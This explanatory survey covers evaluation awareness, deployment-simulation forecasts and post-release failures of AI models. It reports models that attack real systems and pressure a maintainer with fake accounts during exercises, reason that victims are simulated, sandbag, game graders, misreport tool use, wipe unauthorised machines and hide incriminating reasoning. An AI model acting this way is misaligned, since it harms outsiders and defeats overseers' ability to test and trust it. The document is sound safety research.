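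rate in use − rate in the test = (*s* − *u*)(*b*ᵣ − *b*ₜ)

The bias is zero if either bracket is zero. The test understates the failure rate if recognising a test makes the model behave better, and overstates it if recognising a test makes the model behave worse, perhaps because nobody in a simulation can be harmed.

Researchers can ask a model to classify a transcript as a test or real use, or check its reasoning for unprompted mentions of being tested. Both methods provide evidence about *s* and *u*. To estimate *b*ᵣ − *b*ₜ, researchers have to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

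### Recognising a test and mentioning it

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It compared real ChatGPT conversations, traditional tests, and replays in which the model wrote a new answer to a real user's message. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete transcript and classified it as real or a test. Software monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends) and for any discussion of graders or oversight.

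| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentioned an alignment test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100.00% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
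| Private question-answering test | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| Private coding test | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The near-perfect classification of traditional tests does not show that GPT-5.2 would recognise a well-disguised safety test. The classifier relied largely on obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. It also had the whole transcript and a direct question to answer, neither of which a model has in the middle of a task.

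The last four tests measure ability, and the monitor counted only statements about alignment tests, so the zeros do not mean that the model failed to recognise these four as tests.

The estimated bias depends heavily on the measure of test recognition. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the cases it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests. If it recognises a test only when it mentions one, the scheming tests would slightly understate the failure rate, giving 7.3 per cent against about 10 per cent in use. If it recognises every test that the classifier does, the tests would be almost worthless, giving 0.001 per cent against 9.5 per cent in use. The true bias could lie anywhere between these two cases, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or be able to recognise one without ever considering whether it is in one.

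Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem, at least for chat, since the classifier flagged them about as often as real ones. OpenAI uses them to forecast failure rates before release. Agents are harder to replay because their tools read and change files and websites. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses, then asked another model to judge which of two continuations was real. With a basic imitation, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give, when the imitator had the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The researchers had tuned the imitation against this judge, so a different model might still find flaws in it.

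### Reasoning about graders and oversight

Thoughts about testing can affect a model even if it hasn't decided whether it is in a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. For example, a model might follow an instruction because a monitor could notice if it didn't. Schoen, of Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, worry that a model that behaves well for this reason will keep doing so only where it expects somebody to check.

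Researchers studied a stage in the training of OpenAI's o3 model that rewarded success on tasks and came before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during this stage, although the training included no such tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the broader rise in metagaming, or reasoning about being tested, because it also occurred in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives mattered more. In one test, metagaming increased during training when the model learned that a high score would block its release, but did not increase significantly when a low score would do so.

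The effects of later training varied widely between tests. In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of runs by the time of release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing its metagaming down. In a test of whether a model deliberately does badly to avoid an unwelcome consequence, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misbehaviour from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. These are correlations, but they suggest that a model thinking about its graders does not always behave better. It may recognise an alignment test but misjudge what the test rewards.

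### Early experiments on the belief itself

Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 provided some of the first causal evidence that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. When researchers suppressed internal activity they had linked to recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The intervention may have affected more than the model's belief that it was being tested, so the size of that belief's effect is uncertain.

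OpenAI and Apollo Research found an effect in the same direction in o3, which occasionally wrote during tests, "This looks like a test of alignment". In their experiments, awareness of being tested made covert misbehaviour less likely. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cite both models as cases where awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests. A clean result for either model may therefore partly reflect its awareness of being tested.

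### Real systems treated as part of an exercise

In 2026, several models made the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. None of the four prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. All four stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

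Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into neighbouring systems after its own target shut down. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's machine after the command it used to try to abandon its task did not work.

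Two of the four models, Mythos 5 and the research model, repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Opus 4.7 described its target as a real website with real users but still treated it as part of the exercise. The early Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated, but in 87 per cent of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. A failure rate cannot be calculated from that total, because a model could attack a real system only in runs where it could reach one. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released products, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

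In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run in isolation, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1 per cent of it as real.

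Interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity, weakly suggested that Mythos 5 had unexpressed doubts about whether its environment was simulated. The tools detected an internal signal that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 steps where the model called it simulated. Anthropic considers this inconclusive because the tools can produce false readings.

### Changing the evidence in the incidents

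To find out whether the models' stated beliefs had caused their behaviour, Anthropic restarted the runs from key moments with altered evidence. When a rerun lasted several turns, a language model imitated outside systems' responses.

| Model | What researchers added | Behaviour measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Acted outside its sandbox | about 45% | about 45% |
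| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Backed off within 10 turns | 5.5% | 100% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the internet was simulated | Backed off within 10 turns | 5.5% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | Acted on the real company's site | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Acted on the real company's site | 69% | 23% |

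The first row comes from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. It acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of reruns without the added signs and 88 per cent with them, but the signs had no clear effect on what it did. A single line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it then looked for a simulated way to upload it.

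Believing that the target was real made the research model behave much better. Opus 4.7 already described its target as real, and its behavior depended instead on whether it had permission.

The models' own recent actions mattered too. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder to attack only the named systems was the last thing it read, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A red team that repeats the rules just before the decisive step may therefore see better behaviour than users will in a long task.

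### Telling Mythos 5 that the target was real

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also had an incident in July 2026 while running capture-the-flag exercises, for which it had deliberately given the models internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

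*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes an offline replay of the worst case. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, so the model periodically writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real.

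The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs that included 16 clarifications, which by the rule of three puts the true rate above about 88 per cent. Yet when researchers interrupted to ask about the attack, the model usually answered after only about four clarifications that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. A test that relied on asking Mythos 5 about the attack would have missed the failure.

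A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" had a much larger effect, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such an instruction would normally be in a prompt rather than a summary. Timing had an effect in Anthropic's experiment, so the instruction's position may help explain why the model sometimes ignored it.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for answering no. In 90 per cent of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which rewards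 finishing tasks may encourage it, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training to check.

A limitation of the replay is that its clarifications described the simulated surroundings as real, so a model that noticed flaws in the simulation would have had some reason to disbelieve the clarifications. This excuse is less convincing for Mythos 5 because the original attack was on a real person.

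### Being judged and being in a simulation

Thinking it is in a test can make a model behave better or worse. A model that thinks someone is judging its conduct may restrain itself, as Sonnet 4.5 and o3 did, while one that thinks its victims are imaginary may attack them more readily. If only the first effect existed, convincing a model that its target was real would make it behave worse. Instead, Mythos 5 carried on as before and the research model stopped. A cybersecurity exercise can encourage both beliefs at once, so testers cannot assume in which direction its results will be wrong.

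Järviniemi and colleagues encountered both problems when they tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and Opus 5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate may overstate how often it would target real people. Newer Anthropic models often suspected an alignment test, so their low rates may understate how often they would do so. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, but when asked about the exercise's purpose, it answered correctly 45 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore cannot say how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 is due to better alignment and how much to better recognition of tests.

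Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. OpenAI has found statements of this kind in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, where the work is real. Suppose one session in 100 were simulated and the model said so every time. If 0.76 per cent of the real sessions contained the same statement, about 43 per cent of all such statements would come from real work. The incidents also support the recommendation, since Mythos 5 made the same claim while attacking real systems. A clean result is more suspect when the model has said that it is in an alignment test.

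Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests did not reveal a risk of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. It has since added one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. In UK AISI's exercises, the two newer models had tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1 per cent of runs. The two tests count different actions, but given the gap, neither figure should be treated as a property of the model. In Anthropic's exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

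## Forecasts made before release and checked against live traffic

Developers can test a new model by replaying real conversations with it, which avoids some of the problems of artificial tests. They can then check the results against what the model does after release. OpenAI calls this form of operational testing deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues used it to forecast how often several OpenAI models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with live traffic. Their figures on evaluation awareness come from the same study.

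### From old conversations to a forecast

To make the forecasts, the researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply, with tools and settings as close as possible to those in production. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any important ones, finalise the instructions for the model that grades replies, and record the share of replies it flags in each category. They freeze these shares as their forecasts. After release, they run the same grader on replies from production and compare the two sets of rates.

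Using the same grader for the simulation and production makes the comparison fair, but it can also hide the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all harmful replies in both, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. They used the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of the last three models. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime and replies that encourage delusions. Most of the others concerned honesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. The researchers excluded enterprise accounts, programmatic access, coding agents, temporary chats, conversations with attached files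 and users who had not let OpenAI use their data. The results therefore describe only ordinary consumer chat.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the production results. The main results use the April forecasts.

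### Predicting which way the rates would move

Across the 60 forecasts, forecast and production rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean the points formed a perfect straight line. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a model misbehaved in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

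These figures are less impressive than they seem, because a high correlation is easy to achieve when some categories are 100 times as common as others. Even without a simulation, one could have guessed that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts more often than it would produce extremist content. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5 for both methods.

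Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is harder. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a fixed collection of production prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of harmful content over three releases, for a total of 27 cases. In 13 of them, the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 cases, and the Challenging Prompts did in 7. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they drew no bad answers from any model and so could not indicate a change. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the Challenging Prompts 16 times.

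OpenAI chose the Challenging Prompts for their difficulty, without trying to match how often users send such requests. They fall short of a full red-team exercise because nobody follows up an odd answer or adapts an attack. The result is good evidence that a random sample predicts trends better than a set of hard cases does, as the theory of operational testing would suggest, but it doesn't show which method finds more of the dangerous failures.

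### No overall gain over the previous model's rates

The simulation did less well against a simpler method, which assumes that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The registered test gave a *p*-value of 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

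The test scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If the forecast rate is *p*, and the grader flags *K* of *N* production replies, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score is better. The table gives some of the rates behind the result, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
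|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common. This success and this error almost cancel in the average, because the score gives most weight to common kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking made the average worse, but the simulation would have been slightly behind even without it.

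Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a forecast of no change was hard to beat. The simulation was closer than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer cannot know before release which categories will change, so the simulation's advantage in those 11 does not change the overall result. But a developer who assumes no change gets no warning of an increase, and a warning like the one about tools is useful even if the average forecast is no better.

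The advantage over the hard prompts is also less certain than the result of 12 out of 13 suggests. To compare rates as well as directions, the researchers used results from three earlier models to convert scores on the hard prompts into estimated production rates. The simulation beat those estimates in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). That figure includes a correction the researchers made after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat it as confirmation. With the forecasts they registered in March, before the release, *p* was 0.13.

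### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had searched the web. For example, it might enter a multiplication into the tool and present the calculation as research. The answer may be correct, but the user is misled about where it came from. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training without doing what its developer intended.

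For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 in every 100,000 replies. The actual rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A developer who relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

OpenAI also presents calculator hacking as a success for the audit step. When the researchers used GPT-5.1 to replay conversations from GPT-5, their automated audit found the behaviour, and they conclude that it would have alerted OpenAI before GPT-5.1 was released. But they ran the audit after they knew about calculator hacking, which was also the most common misaligned behaviour in the releases they studied. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. The audit might miss a rarer or less obvious behaviour.

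Another audit, of about 700,000 production conversations with GPT-5.4, found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 examples on average, and very rarely fewer than ten. To reach this conclusion, the researchers assume that the audit never misses a kind of misbehaviour with ten or more examples, but a single known success cannot establish that.

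### Unfaithful simulation and changing users

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from production, or because users of the new model send different requests. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations after release. Let *F* be the forecast rate, from GPT-5.4 replying in old GPT-5.2 conversations. Let *S* be the simulated rate when it replies in conversations from its own release, and *A* the actual rate in production. Then

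*F*/*A* = (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*A*)

The first factor on the right compares two simulations that differ only in the conversations, so it measures the change in what users ask. The second compares simulated and real replies in the same kind of conversation, so it measures the flaws in the simulation. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below.

Flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in requests therefore accounts for at most a factor of about 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, and the simulation accounts for the remaining factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from that used in production, which they say they have since fixed.

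This is encouraging, because developers can repair their own software but cannot control what users ask. It also means the 21-fold error does not measure how much users had changed. But the three releases were successive versions of one chatbot, so the study does not show how much requests would change after a major new product or ability.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's average rate could be wrong for a given week. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates while the same model was in use, and found that rates typically varied more within a release than they changed from one release to the next. For the categories that varied most, the change between releases was larger. OpenAI sometimes changed the model's standing instructions and other settings during a release, so the weekly variation does not come from users alone.

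Whatever the cause, the age of the conversations matters. The study's GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January 2026, almost six weeks before its first GPT-5.4 conversations. The researchers sampled from a long period to cover a wide range of uses, but now think the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

OpenAI uses simulated tools when it replays coding agents' work, because a replay on live systems could cause the data loss it was meant to predict. OpenAI reports that, in a trial on about 120,000 sessions by its employees, replaying GPT-5.4's work with the same model produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones.

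OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a forecast that OpenAI could compare with real use by its own staff. A simulation that replayed sessions indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, would take severely misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. In one session, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it wiped three others without asking. However, some of the replayed sessions came from employees already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based wholly on old traffic.

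For the next major model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 severe flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to be due to chance. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

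Two things make the improvement harder to interpret. Astra mentioned being in a test in 9.6 per cent of the replays, compared with 0.76 per cent for the models in the original sessions. The gap between Astra and Sol remained, however, when OpenAI excluded these cases. The grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information, so the grader may have failed to flag some of Astra's misbehaviour.

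### Checks on later models and checks by outsiders

A developer can compare its forecasts with production rates only if it keeps its methods stable, so improving a simulation can make earlier forecasts impossible to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included forecasts for ordinary chat but called the method experimental, with "sometimes significant biases". By July 2026, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's production rates.

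OpenAI could still replay GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 to check how faithful the new simulation was. OpenAI reports median errors of a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. These checks measure only errors caused by the simulation, not those caused by changes in what users ask. The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol included no calculator hacking. The method had badly underestimated it for GPT-5.4, so that result needs confirmation from live traffic.

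All these results come from OpenAI, which wrote the graders and holds the conversations. In a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, a reader asked what makes a model suspect a test during a replay. One reply cited tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it. Tool failures also often lead models to misbehave. A replay that resembles production on average could therefore be least realistic in the situations that matter most for safety.

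Outsiders can try the method on public data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used for their forecasts. The conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of those sampled have only one or two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll, who work on OpenAI's own study, had five newer OpenAI models write the final replies and compared the results with production traffic.

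Across three of the models, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI traffic. In 63.9 per cent of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, when guessing would be right half the time. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the one in production, so even very old requests can expose new kinds of misbehaviour.

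Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll say the errors for these were about 37 times as large as for other categories. That figure must depend on how they averaged, since they also give a mean error of only 3.6 for a group of eight categories that includes all six. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the mean error for the eight categories from 3.6 to 4.0, and detection of concealed uncertainty worsened most.

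Public conversations can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. The resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that probes for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, for the 11 models that appeared in both. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings mostly reflect common faults, such as poor judgement about when to refuse, though the match might also mean that ordinary chat gives clues about high-stakes behaviour. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models.

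### Rare failures and new abilities

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a replay of a million. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Red teamers can make a dangerous request directly, however rarely ordinary users make it.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could use importance sampling to replay more of the conversations likely to cause problems. This would help with rare requests that users have already made, but not with failures that depend on requests they could not yet make. People chatting with a model that cannot control a browser have no reason to ask it to complete a purchase, so replaying their conversations will not show how a newer model that can control one handles purchases.

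Replays are also a poor substitute for an adaptive attacker, because the user's messages are fixed and the new model writes only one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts covered average rates in ordinary traffic, not deliberate attacks.

GPT-6 Astra's results show how much the choice of test can matter. In the replay of employees' coding tasks, 0.063 per cent of its turns were flagged as severe. UK AISI gave the same model difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment that seemed to have internet access by accident. OpenAI reports that when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. The tests count different actions, and Astra's suspicion that such exercises are simulated may inflate the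 12 per cent figure. But a developer with only the replay results would have had little reason to look for this behaviour.

Once a red team has found such a failure, a developer can add it to the behaviours the grader looks for and use replays to estimate whether ordinary users are likely to encounter it.

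## Failures in released systems that earlier testing missed

Comparing forecasts with live traffic shows how far off a test usually is. To learn why testing missed a particular failure, we need the company's explanation of what happened. Four such explanations from 2025 describe failures with different causes: new training, faulty software around the model, a change to a chatbot's instructions, and long conversations.

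### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

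OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

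Testing changes separately can miss their combined effect, even when the individual effects only add up. Suppose a model gives sycophantic answers to 10 per cent of prompts, and three changes each add 3 percentage points. In a test with 500 prompts per version, a 3-point rise would usually be too small to distinguish from chance, so each change would probably pass. With all three changes, the model would give sycophantic answers to 19 per cent of prompts, a rise that the same test would almost certainly detect.

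OpenAI tested the combined update, but not for sycophancy. Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally gave good results. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert staff who chatted with the model before launch thought it "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

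The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which the update had also trained the model to earn. A model that has learned to win approval through flattery should do well on such a test.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. It monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

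OpenAI does not say in the post that anyone red-teamed this update. It lists red teaming as a step for frontier models and risky new product features, and its other safety tests focused on harm caused by malicious users. The case is therefore evidence of a gap in OpenAI's review process, but not evidence that a red team looked for sycophancy and missed it.

A small red-teaming exercise would very likely have found the sycophancy if someone had told the testers to look for it. They could have described a foolish plan to the old and new versions of the model and compared the answers. OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process after the rollback, so such tests were feasible. But finding the problem would have helped only if OpenAI had acted on it, and the company had already gone ahead despite its testers' unease. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems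 of this kind even when A/B tests look good.

### Three bugs in the software that runs Claude

A model can also get worse for users even when nobody has retrained it. In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received poor answers because of three bugs in the software and servers that run the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the dates and effects.

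| Fault | Began | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and to 16% in the worst hour | New routing from 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September |
| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts, and obvious errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
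| A code change exposed a compiler bug | 25–26 August | The model sometimes failed to consider the likeliest next word | Rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. These checks missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and the test scores were noisy. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

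A bug like the routing fault can be hard to find by sampling. If 0.8 per cent of requests were misrouted, a tester who sent 375 independent requests would have a 95 per cent chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. But follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first, so a long test in one session could easily miss the fault. A tester who did reach a wrong server would still have had to notice that the answer was worse than usual.

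The compiler bug was even harder to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

A red team testing these models before release could not have found the first two faults, because they did not exist yet, and the old workaround would have hidden the third. A team attacking the live service might have come across the stray characters, but scanning answers for them with a program would take less work, and Anthropic has since added such tests. The company describes the harm as a loss of quality and reports no effect on the models' safeguards.

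### Old instructions in Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that affects the instructions Grok receives. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed the update for bringing back old instructions. One of these told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of a post and reply like a human, which led it to echo extremist posts in the same thread.

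The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company says it noticed the bad responses on the morning of 8 July. In a passage quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), it also thanked X users for helping to identify the problem. To find the lines responsible, xAI ran experiments with parts of the instructions removed.

xAI later told US lawmakers that it conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok, according to a letter obtained by Jewish Insider. But it also called this update unintended, and it did not say whether anyone had tested the complete bot with the old instructions. The letter states that the model's parameters and training had not changed and that the fault was confined to the software connecting the bot to X. If so, a red team could have tested the model thoroughly and reported its results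 accurately, and the report would still have been a poor guide to what Grok posted on 8 July.

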